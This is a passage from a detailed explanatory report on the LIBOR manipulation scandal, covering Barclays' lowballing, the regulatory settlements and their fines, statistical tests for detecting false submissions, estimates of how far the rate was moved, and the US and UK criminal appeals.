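It is less clear how high up the order came from. The CFTC attributed it to certain members of senior management. The FSA wrote that senior managers were worried about the press coverage and that less senior managers then gave the instructions, whose origin it called "unclear". The accounts differ partly because the CFTC counted the treasury managers who spoke to the submitters as senior. Neither document names an executive as the source of the order.

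### Warnings inside Barclays

Submitters objected repeatedly. In December 2007 one wrote to his supervisor that Barclays and the other panel banks were submitting "patently false rates". He said he was paying 5.40% for one-month dollars while submitting 5.30%. The email reached the compliance department, but the compliance officer who called the FSA that week did not mention it and never spoke to the submitter.

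In October 2008, after the call between Tucker and Diamond, a submitter told managers and compliance staff that he would break the BBA's rules until senior managers withdrew their instruction or the BBA changed the rules. The CFTC (2012) quotes another message, in which the main dollar submitter said he would "reluctantly, gradually and artificially" bring his figures into line. A compliance officer replied to the first email that Barclays should follow the rules, and thought this would be enough, but a senior manager repeated the instruction three days later. Compliance staff already knew of the CFTC's investigation by then, but the FSA did not hear about the instruction until November 2009.

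Barclays had hinted to officials that it was understating its rates, and the FSA treated this as a mitigating factor. But the bank had also misled officials. When the FSA asked in March 2008 what Barclays was paying to borrow, the bank was paying 20 basis points above LIBOR for one-year dollars. After a manager and a submitter discussed this, Barclays replied that it was paying LIBOR.

The bank had no specific controls over its submissions until December 2009, and did not spot-check the submissions against its actual loans until May 2010. The FSA asked three managers who was responsible for controls on the desk that made the submissions. They gave three different answers, and none accepted that the job was theirs.

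### The price of settling first

On 27 June 2012 Barclays agreed to pay the CFTC $200 million, the largest civil fine in that agency's history, and the Justice Department $160 million. The FSA fined the bank £59.5 million, after a 30% discount for settling early. The three penalties totaled $453 million, according to *Barclays settles allegations that it manipulated key lending rates* (Gandel, 2012).

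The Justice Department agreed not to prosecute Barclays. Corporate Crime Reporter's *No Criminal Prosecution Against Barclays* quotes the department's explanation that Barclays was the first bank to cooperate in a meaningful way and that it disclosed facts the government did not then know. Within a week, however, the chairman, Marcus Agius, the chief executive, Bob Diamond, and the chief operating officer, Jerry del Missier, had announced their resignations.

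### What the other banks' files added

UBS settled in December 2012 over a much larger operation. The FSA found at least 2,000 written requests at the bank and at least 45 people who took part in the manipulation or knew about it. UBS traders also worked through interdealer brokers, who match banks that want to trade and tell them current market rates. The broker ICAP spread false yen rates for more than four years to help a senior trader at UBS's Japanese arm, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Charges ICAP Europe Limited with Manipulation of Yen LIBOR*. The trader was Tom Hayes, whose criminal conviction the UK Supreme Court quashed in 2025.

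Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) had also asked brokers for help. In *Chairman Gary Gensler's Opening Remarks at Roundtable on Financial Market Benchmarks*, Gensler (2013) spoke of evidence of collusion at all three banks that had settled by then. The CFTC found that some RBS employees continued their misconduct after they knew that it was investigating dollar LIBOR. Similarly, in April 2011, three years into the inquiry, a Barclays trader agreed to an outsider's request for a high EURIBOR submission.

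At the Dutch bank Rabobank, managers also took part. The CFTC's *Examples of Misconduct From Written Communications* includes an August 2005 email in which the manager of the dollar desk asks a senior manager for the highest possible six-month figure, and the senior manager agrees to try. The CFTC also found that Rabobank's yen submitter colluded with the yen submitter at Lloyds TSB. This was more direct than the method at Barclays, where traders passed requests between banks and then had to persuade their own submitters.

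The Lloyds case also covered HBOS, which Lloyds took over in January 2009. In the last quarter of 2008, when HBOS was failing, its staff lowered the bank's sterling and dollar submissions. The Journal had singled out HBOS and four other banks in May 2008, but the CFTC's finding concerns a later period and does not confirm the newspaper's estimate.

Deutsche Bank paid the most, partly because of how it treated the investigators. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which replaced the FSA in 2013, found that the bank had given it a false assurance about its LIBOR controls. The bank had also wrongly told the FCA that its German regulator had forbidden it to share a report, and had mistakenly destroyed 482 tapes of calls that the FCA had ordered it to keep.

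The table gives the main settlement for each bank, with totals at the exchange rates of the time.

| Bank and date | American penalties | Other penalties | Total, $ billion | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barclays, 27 June 2012 | CFTC $200m; Justice Department $160m | FSA £59.5m | 0.45 | Trader requests, coordination, lowballing |
| UBS, 19 December 2012 | CFTC $700m; Justice Department $500m | FSA £160m; Swiss regulator CHF 59m | 1.52 | Trader requests, collusion, use of brokers, lowballing |
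| RBS, 6 February 2013 | CFTC $325m; Justice Department $150m | FSA £87.5m | 0.61 | Trader requests, collusion, use of brokers |
| Rabobank, 29 October 2013 | CFTC $475m; Justice Department $325m | FCA £105m; Dutch prosecutors €70m | 1.07 | Trader requests, collusion between submitters |
| Lloyds, 28 July 2014 | CFTC $105m; Justice Department $86m | FCA £105m | 0.37 | Collusion with Rabobank, lowballing at HBOS |
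| Deutsche Bank, 23 April 2015 | CFTC $800m; Justice Department $775m; New York State $600m | FCA £226.8m | 2.52 | Trader requests, collusion, misleading the FCA |
| **Total** | | | **6.54** | |

The CFTC's six penalties add up to $2.605 billion. Penalties of $65 million for ICAP and $1.2 million for a smaller broker, RP Martin, bring the total to $2.67 billion, which is consistent with the figure of over $2.6 billion that the CFTC (2015) gave for interest-rate benchmarks. Another release the same day gave a total of over $2.7 billion because it included a $115 million case about a different benchmark, for swap rates.

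The table's total is only approximate. It includes the part of Lloyds's British fine that was for manipulating another rate to reduce fees the bank owed the Bank of England, and it leaves out later settlements by Citigroup and Société Générale. In 2015, UBS paid another $203 million and agreed to plead guilty to wire fraud after misconduct in currency trading broke the terms of its LIBOR agreement, according to the Department of Justice's *Five Major Banks Agree to Parent Level Guilty Pleas* (2017).

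### The European cartel cases

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, pursued the collusion separately. It fined banks for sharing information and coordinating on derivatives tied to the benchmarks. It gave full immunity to the first member of each cartel to report it.

| Decision | Benchmark | Fined | Immune | Original fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | EURIBOR | Deutsche Bank, Société Générale, RBS | Barclays | €1,043m |
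| December 2013 | Yen LIBOR | RBS, Deutsche Bank, JPMorgan, Citigroup, RP Martin | UBS | €670m |
| October 2014 | Swiss franc LIBOR | JPMorgan | RBS | €62m |
| December 2016 | EURIBOR | Crédit Agricole, HSBC, JPMorgan | None | €485m |

These fines came to €2.26 billion. The Commission later cut Société Générale's fine by €218 million because the bank had supplied the wrong sales figures, and appeals changed some of the others.

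The Commission estimated that immunity saved Barclays about €690 million and UBS about €2.5 billion, more than UBS paid in all its LIBOR settlements with other authorities. This gave each member of a cartel a strong reason to report it before another did, but a bank that had lowballed on its own had no such reason, since acting alone was not a cartel.

### Seven years and five months

How long detection took depends on where one starts counting.

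| Starting point | Date | Time to the first penalty, 27 June 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the trader requests that the FSA found | January 2005 | 7 years 5 months |
| Barclays starts lowballing | Late August 2007 | 4 years 10 months |
| The Journal's first article and the CFTC's first inquiries | April 2008 | 4 years 2 months |
| Barclays compliance staff know of the CFTC investigation | October 2008 | 3 years 8 months |

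The investigations covered 2005 to 2009 and did not establish when the manipulation began. *How gaming Libor became business as usual* (2012) reports that interviews with dozens of traders suggested it began in the 1990s. It also cites a letter in the CFTC's archives that warned of possible manipulation well before 2008.

Lowballing came under public suspicion within months because outsiders could compare submissions with other prices. The traders' requests had gone on for more than three years without prompting an investigation when the Journal published its article. Regulators investigating lowballing found the requests in the banks' messages, with help from Barclays. The FSA wrote that its investigation would have taken much longer without Barclays' cooperation.

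The evidence was on Barclays's own systems, and the CFTC concluded that ordinary daily supervision and an occasional review of messages should have uncovered the requests.

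## What could statistics detect, and how far was the rate moved?

Economists could show that dollar LIBOR was too low during the crisis, and they found signs that traders had influenced submissions as early as 2005. None of their tests could prove that a particular bank had lied on a particular day. Most estimates put the three-month rate between 2 and 30 basis points too low from late 2007 to 2010, with the largest errors in the months after Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. Before the crisis, traders' requests probably moved the rate by less than one basis point.

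### Suspiciously similar figures

*Libor manipulation?* (Abrantes-Metz, Kraten and colleagues, 2012) was the first detailed academic test, and it extended the Journal's CDS comparison. It compared LIBOR with other short-term borrowing rates, looked for odd patterns in the individual submissions, and compared each bank's submissions with its CDS price and stock-market value. It divided January 2007 to May 2008 into three periods, with breaks on 9 August 2007, when BNP Paribas suspended its funds and central banks intervened, and on 17 April 2008, when the Journal reported that the BBA would investigate.

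In the calm months before August 2007, the banks' one-month submissions on any given day were so close together that Abrantes-Metz and colleagues could not statistically distinguish their variance from zero. Economists who look for cartels treat such low variance as a warning sign, because firms that have fixed a price stop responding to their own costs. In Youle's data on three-month submissions from January 2005 to January 2011, 41% of figures were unchanged from the bank's figure the day before, even though related market rates had often changed.

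Much of this uniformity has an innocent explanation. Before the crisis, lenders saw little risk in any large bank, and submitters rounded about 65% of their figures to a whole basis point and another 25% to half a basis point. Two banks whose borrowing costs differed by a quarter of a basis point would often have submitted the same number. Uniform figures are also poor evidence that traders influenced submissions, because such influence tends to move one bank's figure away from the rest.

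A second anomaly, harder to explain away, is that banks whose debt cost more to insure did not tend to submit higher rates. According to Bonaldi, Abrantes-Metz and colleagues found this, as did Michaud and Upper. He suggests that lowballing may be the reason, since the riskiest banks had most to hide. King and Lewis studied a longer period, from August 2007 to June 2013, and found that the correlation across banks between submissions and the price of this insurance, credit default swaps (CDS), averaged less than 0.15 at every loan length. Lenders' ignorance of CDS prices is not a good explanation, because eleven of the panel banks were among the fourteen dealers that handled about 80% of all CDS trading.

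Abrantes-Metz and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the evidence was inconsistent with effective manipulation of LIBOR's overall level. This conclusion is more defensible than it looks in hindsight. Their data ran from 1990 to May 2008, ending before the worst of the crisis. False submissions can also leave the average almost unchanged, because the trim removes some of them and others offset one another. The conclusion does not rule out a small distortion, since comparing LIBOR with other market rates could easily miss a few basis points.

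Abrantes-Metz and two other economists also tested the submissions against Benford's law, which describes how often each digit appears in many kinds of data. Youle reports that they found the digits highly irregular. A rate that barely moves for months will repeat its digits even when banks report honestly, so the result is grounds for an investigation but weak evidence of fraud.

### A pile-up at the cutoff

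Snider and Youle looked for a pattern that should appear if banks misreported rates for profit, but not if they did so to avoid looking weak. Their test depends on how LIBOR's trimmed mean treats a figure near the edge of the middle group.

In the invented panel of sixteen banks, the average excludes the four lowest figures, the highest of which is 3.09%. Suppose that three banks with true costs of 3.11%, 3.12% and 3.13% all have contracts that gain from a low fixing. If enough money is at stake, all three will submit 3.09%, the same figure that another bank submitted honestly, because going lower would earn them nothing more.

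Now suppose the same banks have no such contracts, and each only wants to look 3 basis points safer than it is.

| True borrowing cost (%) | Submission to profit from a low fixing (%) | Submission to look safer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.11 | 3.09 | 3.08 |
| 3.12 | 3.09 | 3.09 |
| 3.13 | 3.09 | 3.10 |

Banks protecting their reputations submit figures that stay as far apart as before. Someone judging a bank's health may care that it is paying more than its rivals, but has no reason to care whether its figure is fourth or fifth from the bottom. Fear of standing out could push figures together, but towards the middle of the panel. The two motives are harder to tell apart at the top cutoff, because a bank embarrassed to be among the four highest might also stop just below them. Bunching at the bottom cutoff is therefore better evidence of profit-seeking than bunching at the top.

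Banks can also submit the same figure because they have the same costs, so Snider and Youle had to estimate how much bunching to expect. They predicted each bank's three-month dollar submission from the panel's recent submissions. Their statistical model allowed similar banks to move together over the long run, but it did not allow a bank's costs to follow whichever bank was fourth from the bottom. If JPMorgan is usually fourth and Citigroup is close to it, the two may have similar costs. But if JPMorgan moves away and Citigroup keeps matching whichever bank is now fourth, similar costs no longer explain the match.

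They then counted how often a bank's submission was up to one basis point below the fourth-lowest of the other fifteen. A bank trying to lower the fixing gains nothing by going below that figure, so cheating should result in fewer submissions in this range than predicted.

| Period | Predicted share of submissions just below the cutoff | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| January 2005 – July 2007 | 14.1% | 6.7% |
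| August 2007 – August 2008 | 8.3% | 5.5% |
| September 2008 – January 2009 | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| February – September 2009 | 7.8% | 6.2% |
| October 2009 – January 2011 | 10.8% | 10.7% |

The gap was widest before the crisis, when Barclays traders were already sending requests and nobody outside the banks had raised an alarm. It then narrowed. In the last period it disappeared at this width but remained when Snider and Youle counted submissions within either half a point or two points of the cutoff. They published a first version in 2010, before any bank had admitted anything.

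Almost every bank failed the test in the early years. The test can flag honest banks, so these failures don't prove that the practice was much more widespread than the settlements showed. When Youle ran it on 500 days of simulated data in which twelve banks sometimes cheated, it flagged a cheating bank in 42–60% of runs, depending on how much the cheating banks had at stake, and an honest one in 11–29%. At this significance level, it should flag an honest bank only about 5% of the time. The rate is higher because the cheating banks crowd around whichever bank is in fourth place, which makes that bank look as though it is bunching too. The result is therefore stronger evidence about the panel as a whole than about any one member.

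The bunching test also can show little about when manipulation occurred, because it needs hundreds of days of pooled submissions. Snider and Youle did look at how bunching changed over time, and found that different banks seemed to push in opposite directions and that the groups kept changing. This pattern fits occasional cooperation better than one standing cartel.

### What were banks really paying?

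Bunching is evidence of a motive but gives only a rough idea of how wrong the rate was. To measure the error, economists needed evidence of what banks paid to borrow. Dennis Kuo, David Skeie and James Vickery compared LIBOR from 2007 to 2009 with banks' bids for loans that the Federal Reserve auctioned and with loans inferred from Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's payment system. *Leaving LIBOR* (Romero, 2018) reports that LIBOR generally moved with these measures but was consistently 20 to 30 basis points below them. The three economists considered several explanations and judged the gap consistent with banks trying not to look distressed.

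Youle describes an earlier version of this work differently. He says it found that LIBOR was 10 to 30 basis points too low just after Bear Stearns and Lehman failed, and statistically indistinguishable from the other measures the rest of the time. A gap that lasted a few weeks after each failure would have cost lenders far less than one that lasted two years.

Both yardsticks have faults. The auctioned loans required collateral, unlike LIBOR loans. Fedwire does not label a payment as a loan, so researchers look for pairs of payments that could be one. If $100 million goes from one bank to another and $100.7 million comes back three months later, the pair looks like a loan at about 2.8% a year, but it could be something else. King and Lewis cite research showing that this matching can produce large errors. It also produces no rate when banks are not lending, as often happened at longer maturities.

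Other economists found a similar problem in euros. Cassola, Hortaçsu and Kastl used banks' bids at European Central Bank auctions to estimate the most they would pay for a loan backed by collateral. Bonaldi reports that EURIBOR submissions in 2007 and 2008 were usually below those estimates, although EURIBOR was a rate for unsecured loans and should have been higher. EURIBOR and euro LIBOR could therefore both have been too low, which weakens the reassurance that the Bank for International Settlements drew from their close match in March 2008.

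For dollars, the longest comparison used the Eurodollar deposit rate, the Federal Reserve series that Peng had relied on. Before August 2007, banks' submissions were usually 6 to 12 basis points above this rate. LIBOR then fell below it and stayed there until early 2012, mostly by 10 to 40 points. American Banker's *Giving the Lie to Libor* describes risk consultant Donald van Deventer's finding that from 2007 the series was far above what several banks reported paying. These comparisons include the calm years that Salmon had found missing from the Journal's chart, when the two rates behaved normally. But the series came from a broker's quotes, which tended towards the high end of what banks were paying. After Lehman's collapse the gap briefly reached about 200 basis points, which is too much to blame on lying alone.

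A rival survey provides a more direct check on lowballing. In June 2008 the broker ICAP launched the New York Funding Rate, whose contributors gave their estimates anonymously, so a high answer could not make anyone look weak. In the few months before Lehman's bankruptcy, LIBOR was on average no more than 1.5 basis points below this rate. Afterwards the gap grew, and it stayed large for at least a year. The small early gap is hard to reconcile with the view that LIBOR was 25 basis points too low that summer. Press attention in April and May may already have pushed banks towards honesty, or contributors to the new survey may have taken LIBOR as their starting point.

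The choice of comparison rate can affect the results more than the rest of the analysis does. In one version of Bonaldi's model, the effect of reputation depends on which outside rate represents market-wide borrowing costs. The figures are average misreporting per bank, in basis points.

| Period | Using the Eurodollar deposit rate | Using the New York Funding Rate |
|---|---|---|
| March – September 2008, before Lehman | 17 | 1 |
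| September – December 2008, after Lehman | 93 | 15 |

### Separating fear from dishonesty

A bank's borrowing rate can rise because lenders think it may fail, or because cash is scarce and every borrower has to pay more. An economist who mistakes either effect for lying will misjudge the size of the lie. King and Lewis tried to measure all three at once, using submissions from 17 banks for five loan lengths between August 2007 and June 2013.

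They first subtracted a nearly risk-free rate from each submission. They then treated what was left as the sum of three parts:

reported spread = scarcity of cash + (sensitivity to risk × the bank's CDS price) + misreporting

King and Lewis assumed that, at a given loan length, scarcity of cash affects every bank equally, while risk affects each bank according to its CDS price. Misreporting can then show up in two ways: risky banks submit figures closer to the average than their CDS prices justify, and the whole panel's figures are too low when CDS prices are far apart. King and Lewis fitted a curve through each bank's CDS prices for each day and read off the price matching the loan's length, to avoid comparing five-year insurance with three-month loans.

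On average, scarcity of cash added 31 basis points to the three-month rate and the risk of default added 18, while misreporting lowered it by 5. Misreporting was worst in early 2009, at 25 to 30 basis points in the paper's detailed results and up to 35 in its introduction. With misreporting left out of the model, credit risk seemed to have little or no effect on what banks paid each other, even around the failure of Lehman. Anyone who took LIBOR at face value when studying the crisis could have made the same mistake.

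From mid-2011, fears about European government debt made banks look about as risky as they had in 2008 and 2009, judging by CDS prices. King and Lewis found much less misreporting in this later period, and it was not statistically significant. By then the banks knew regulators were investigating. The comparison suggests that scrutiny kept banks more honest even when they had a similar reason to lie.

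Some of these results depend on the model's assumptions. A bank with plenty of customer deposits may need to borrow less than its rivals and pay a lower rate, but the model would count its low submissions as partly false. The model also assumes that lies grow when banks' CDS prices diverge, which makes it more likely to place the worst misreporting in early 2009, when those prices peaked. Because King and Lewis used weekly averages, they could not have detected a trader getting a rate raised on Monday and lowered on Tuesday.

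### Did the tests pick the right banks?

Bank records that came out later can be used to check these methods. Bonaldi estimated how much each bank's concern for its reputation lowered its average three-month dollar submission. For four of the banks, there is good evidence of what managers had ordered.

| Bank | Evidence from inside the bank | Bonaldi's estimate, basis points |
|---|---|---|
| UBS | Told submitters to err on the low side from August 2007, then to aim for the middle after April 2008 | 3.4 before mid-March 2008, 0.9 from then until Lehman's bankruptcy |
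| Société Générale | An executive ordered lower submissions on 21 May 2010, according to the Department of Justice | 26.3 in 2010, the highest on the panel |
| Barclays | Lowballed from late August 2007 | 0 until the end of 2008 |
| HBOS | Lowered its dollar submissions in the last quarter of 2008 | 6 after Lehman's bankruptcy, third-lowest of sixteen banks |

The results for UBS and Société Générale are impressive because Bonaldi used only the submissions. UBS's estimate fell more than any other bank's in the spring and summer of 2008. But Bonaldi also estimated that a trading motive pushed Société Générale's submissions up by 20 points, nearly cancelling the effect of reputation. That is hard to believe of a single bank, and the estimates for individual banks may be much less reliable than the averages.

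Bonaldi's method clearly missed both Barclays and HBOS, for the same reason. He assumed that all the panel banks had the same average borrowing cost, so he took a persistently low submission as a sign of lowballing. A troubled bank that pays far more than the others to borrow, but submits a rate close to the average, therefore looks honest.

The zero for Barclays also affects the total. Bonaldi calculated his minimum by assuming that the bank with the weakest sign of lowballing was not lowballing at all. Until the end of 2008 that bank was Barclays, whose staff were complaining in writing about the false rates they were submitting. Bonaldi's estimate of the panel's error should rise by one basis point for every basis point by which Barclays was understating its three-month rate, so his minimums may be low.

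Other methods selected different banks. *The manipulation of LIBOR and related interest rates* compared submissions with a theoretical rate built from CDS prices and with the borrowing cost implied by exchange rates and interest rates in other currencies. It found inconsistencies at Barclays and HSBC. Barclays later admitted lowballing, but HSBC was not among the six banks that had settled with regulators over LIBOR by April 2015. The HSBC result could be a false alarm or a case that nobody proved. An investigator with limited staff could reasonably have used any of these tests to decide where to look first, but would still have needed the bank's messages to prove manipulation.

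### How far off was the rate?

The main estimates for three-month dollar LIBOR measure different things, so averaging them would mean little. A positive figure means the published rate was too low.

| Estimate | Period | Motives included | Error, basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuo and colleagues, as reported by Romero | 2007–2009 | All | 20–30 |
| King and Lewis | August 2007 – June 2013 | All | 5 on average, 25–30 at the peak |
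| Bonaldi, minimum | September 2005 – September 2007 | All | 0.6 |
| Bonaldi, minimum | September 2007 – September 2008 | All | about 2 |
| Bonaldi, minimum | September – December 2008 | All | 22 |
| Bonaldi, minimum | 2009 and 2010 | All | 7–8 |
| Youle | Late 2007 – 2009 | Trading only | 8 |
| Snider and Youle, rough simulation | 2005–2011 | Trading only | over 0.5 |

Estimates for the crisis broadly agree that lowballing took 20 to 30 basis points off the rate at its worst, but they disagree about when. Bonaldi's estimate of the error peaked at 30 points on 24 September 2008, nine days after Lehman's bankruptcy, whereas King and Lewis put the peak several months later. For the spring of 2008, Bonaldi estimated 2 points, while the Journal found a gap of about 25. Bonaldi's figure is too low if Barclays was lowballing by even a few points, and the Journal's is probably too high. About 10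 points would fit the bank's own account, since Barclays told the New York Fed that April that its three-month borrowing cost was 8 to 10 points above the fixing.

Internal New York Fed research from May 2008 shows that one-year dollar LIBOR rose 21 basis points in a week when the rate's accuracy was again in the news. Market prices suggested that much of the increase was unrelated to expected interest-rate changes. Publicity about its accuracy should not have moved an honest rate. However, one-year loans were rarer than three-month loans, so banks could more easily misjudge their rates.

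The effect of the traders' requests is harder to estimate, but before the crisis it was almost certainly small. Bonaldi found an error of only 0.6 basis points, which he considered very weak evidence of manipulation, if any. Eisl and his co-authors calculated that even three banks working together could have moved the dollar rate by only 0.16 points on average in those years. This is consistent with the strong bunching that Snider and Youle found for the same period, because banks can try to move a rate every week and seldom succeed.

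Youle's estimate of 8 points from trading alone during the crisis years is much larger than Bonaldi's, which was under 1 point for every bank before Lehman's bankruptcy. Youle tried to remove the effect of reputation by allowing each bank a fixed level of misreporting in each quarter. This would work if a bank's fear of looking weak stayed constant for three months, but in the autumn of 2008 it could change in a day. When Bonaldi removed reputation from his model, he got errors between 8 points too low and 4 points too high, similar to what earlier studies of the trading motive had found. Some of Youle's 8 points therefore probably came from lowballing.

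An average also understates how much the requests were worth to the traders. If a bank pushed the fixing up by half a point on ten days and down by half a point on ten others, the average error over the month would be zero, but the bank could have profited on all twenty days.

### Who gained and who lost

When LIBOR was too low, anyone who paid interest linked to it gained, and anyone who received it lost. Many of those who gained were ordinary borrowers. In a 2012 calculation that Romero cites, the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland found that about 80% of subprime and about 45% of prime adjustable-rate mortgages in the United States used LIBOR. If the rate was 25 basis points too low when a $200,000 mortgage reset for a year, the homeowner saved about $500 and the mortgage's owner, perhaps a bank or a pension fund, lost the same amount.

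The panel banks had positions on both sides of LIBOR, as lenders, borrowers and swap dealers. In *Financial Market Misconduct and Public Enforcement*, Gandhi, Golez and colleagues used banks' share prices to infer which banks stood to gain from a higher or lower rate. If a bank's shares tend to rise when LIBOR falls, for example, investors may know that it profits from a low rate. King and Lewis report the study's estimate that the panel banks together gained $33 billion between 2001 and 2010 by manipulating the rate to suit their positions. This is well above the roughly $9 billion that Romero gives for the banks' fines. But share prices and LIBOR both react to news about the banking system, so some of the apparent gain may not have come from manipulation.

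Youle writes that an average error of half a basis point amounts to more than a trillion dollars of mispriced contracts. That trillion cannot be money that changed hands over the few years of the study, because half a basis point on $300 trillion is $15 billion a year.

American cities and states were among the first to say they had lost money. A city that borrowed at a floating rate often bought a swap to make its costs predictable, paying a bank a fixed rate and receiving LIBOR. If LIBOR was 25 basis points too low, a city with $100 million of such swaps received $250,000 a year less than it should have. Youle estimated that American local governments lost $455 million in total, based on the $500 billion of swaps they held in 2010 and his estimate that LIBOR was 8 basis points too low.

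That figure is a rough guide at best. At 8 basis points, $500 billion of swaps would lose $400 million a year, so Youle's total is equivalent to about 14 months of losses on the full amount. The real loss depended on several things he could not observe:

- The swaps that local governments held in 2010 were not necessarily the ones they had held in 2008.
- Some swaps may have paid only a fraction of LIBOR, or used a different loan length.
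- If the interest on a city's own debt fell along with LIBOR, it saved on the debt some of what it lost on the swap.
- A city that signed a swap after the lowballing began may have agreed to a lower fixed rate, because the bank was offering terms based on the LIBOR people expected to see published.

On the other hand, Youle counted only the trading motive. Adding the lowballing of late 2008 would make the loss larger.

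### What the lawsuits had to prove

The city of Baltimore, Atlantic Trading USA, Community Bank & Trust and a benefit fund for firefighters and police in New Britain each represented a class of plaintiffs in the American litigation. The brokerage Charles Schwab sued separately. In 2014 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which handles failed American banks, sued sixteen global banks, alleging that manipulation had caused substantial losses at nearly 40 banks that failed during the crisis. A small bank that lent at LIBOR would have earned too little on those loans.

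The settlements with regulators made it much easier for plaintiffs to argue that banks had lied. They were less useful for calculating damages, because they seldom established how far a false submission had moved the published rate. A plaintiff also needed to show that its own contracts had lost money on the relevant dates.

Eurodollar futures show why damages are difficult to calculate. Their price rises when LIBOR falls, so an artificially low LIBOR makes them too expensive. Someone who bought a contract when the rate was 20 basis points too low, and sold it when the rate was still 20 points too low, paid too much but received the same excess on the sale, and so lost nothing. If the error had shrunk to 5 points by the time of the sale, the investor lost 15 points, or $375 on a standard $1 million contract. If it had grown, the investor gained from the manipulation. A court would therefore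 need a reliable estimate of the error on both days, but the economists' estimates for the spring of 2008 ranged from 2 to 25 points.

In 2013, Buchwald ruled on which futures investors had waited too long to sue, which did not require her to calculate anyone's losses. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's case, begun in 2014 over losses from around 2008, was still pending in New York in the autumn of 2018.

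## Was a misleading estimate a crime?

Prosecutors had to prove that an estimate was false, but they did not have to calculate anyone's losses. To decide whether an estimate was false, American judges asked whether the bank could have borrowed at the rate it submitted, while the UK Supreme Court asked whether the submitter believed the figure. By October 2026, appeal courts had overturned the convictions of four people in New York and of eight of the nine people convicted in Britain, but no court had held that traders were entitled to ask for favourable submissions.

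The banks' settlements had left the question open, because a bank could agree to pay a penalty without a jury deciding what its submitters believed.

### Compelled interviews and the first American convictions

In November 2015 a New York jury convicted Anthony Allen and Anthony Conti, who had worked for Rabobank in London, of fraud over the bank's LIBOR submissions. The FCA, the British regulator, had earlier interviewed both men, who could have been jailed for refusing to answer. It then gave records of the interviews to Paul Robson, a former Rabobank submitter against whom it had opened a case. Robson read them closely, later pleaded guilty in the United States, and became an important witness against Allen and Conti.

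The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which hears federal appeals from New York, threw out both convictions in *United States v. Allen* (2017) and dismissed the charges. The Fifth Amendment bars prosecutors from using testimony that the authorities forced a defendant to give. The court held that this applies even when a foreign government forced the testimony lawfully under its own rules. Prosecutors therefore had to prove that the forced testimony Robson read had not shaped his evidence, and they could not.

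The ruling showed that in a joint investigation, one agency's method of getting information quickly can make a witness unusable for another. It did not settle whether Rabobank's submissions were false.

### Could the bank have borrowed at that rate?

The next American appeal did depend on whether the submissions were false. In 2018 a jury convicted two former Deutsche Bank employees, Matthew Connolly and Gavin Black. Connolly had supervised derivatives traders in New York. In November 2005 he told a submitter in London that his desk would prefer a higher one-month dollar rate, because it was due to receive interest on about $15 billion. The submitter had expected to send in 4.29%, but he sent in 4.295% and told Connolly.

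That half a basis point raised the fixing by a sixteenth of a basis point. On $15 billion for one month, the bank gained about $7,800 at the expense of its counterparties.

Prosecutors told the jury that there was only one correct answer each day, because a bank borrows at the lowest rate it can get. The Second Circuit rejected this in January 2022, because trial witnesses had described a range of rates that a bank could have submitted. The BBA's question asked at what rate the bank "could" borrow, so the judges reasoned that an answer was true if the bank could have requested, received and accepted a loan at that rate, whatever the submitter's motive. Prosecutors had many messages, but no evidence that Deutsche Bank could not have borrowed at the rates it submitted.

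The court replaced both convictions with acquittals. Justia's *United States v. Connolly* (2022), a summary of the ruling, adds that the judges did not need to consider the defendants' other arguments.

Leggatt, who wrote the UK Supreme Court's judgment three years later, thought this test made a conviction almost impossible. A bank can always borrow at more than the market rate, so on a literal reading only a submission that was too low could be false. Even then, if nobody was lending for that period that morning, prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that lenders would have refused to lend at the submitted rate.

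The criticism is persuasive, but part of the fault lay with the BBA's wording. If the BBA had asked what rate a bank expected to pay, prosecutors could have argued that an inflated figure misstated the bank's expectation. The prosecutors had also chosen a theory that their own trial evidence contradicted. The submitter had named 4.29% before he changed his mind in response to the request, and that would have been useful evidence in a case about what he believed.

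### Tom Hayes and the other British trials

The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which investigates and prosecutes complex fraud in Britain, took on the LIBOR case in July 2012. It charged every defendant with conspiracy to defraud, which means agreeing with someone else to cause a third party a loss by dishonest means. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, had called this offence an "indefensible anomaly" in 2002. But lying in a benchmark submission was not a specific offence until Parliament made it one in 2012, after the conduct had taken place.

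The first person the SFO prosecuted was Tom Hayes, who had traded yen derivatives in Tokyo for UBS and then Citigroup. American authorities also wanted him, and to avoid extradition he agreed to cooperate with the SFO and plead guilty. He gave the SFO many hours of interviews in the first half of 2013, but withdrew from the agreement that October and later pleaded not guilty. In August 2015, after a 47-day trial, the jury convicted him on all eight counts. The judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison, which the Court of Appeal reduced to 11. Hayes also had to repay £850,000, partly by selling property, according to 5SAH's *Supreme Court Judgment & Central Legal Errors* (2025), an article from a barristers' chambers.

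The charges named 25 people as Hayes's fellow conspirators. The SFO put six of them on trial, all brokers, and a jury acquitted all six in January 2016.

Across all its cases the SFO prosecuted 20 people.

| Case | Defendants | Pleaded guilty | Convicted by a jury | Acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yen LIBOR, Hayes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Yen LIBOR, brokers | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Dollar LIBOR, Barclays staff | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
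| EURIBOR, main case | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| EURIBOR, last case | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **20** | **2** | **7** | **11** |

Juries acquitted 11 of the 18 people who stood trial. A second jury cleared two of them, Stylianos Contogoulas and Ryan Reich, after a retrial of more than a month, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *Two acquitted in Libor trial* (2017). Another four people whom the SFO had charged over EURIBOR never stood trial. French and German courts refused to extradite them, and the SFO stopped pursuing them in 2020, according to FinanceFeeds' *UK Serious Fraud Office confirms withdrawal of European Arrest Warrants*.

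Juries do not give reasons for their verdicts, so an acquittal could mean that jurors thought the submissions were genuine, or that they thought the defendant had not realised he was doing anything dishonest.

### What Hayes's jury was not asked

Hayes never denied asking for submissions that suited his trades. He told the SFO that on any morning banks could borrow at several rates a basis point or so apart, and that each was a true answer to the BBA's question. He said he nearly always asked for "high" or "low" and hardly ever for a particular number. If a submitter was choosing between two figures, Hayes wanted the one that helped him. He said it would have been wrong to ask for a figure far outside the range.

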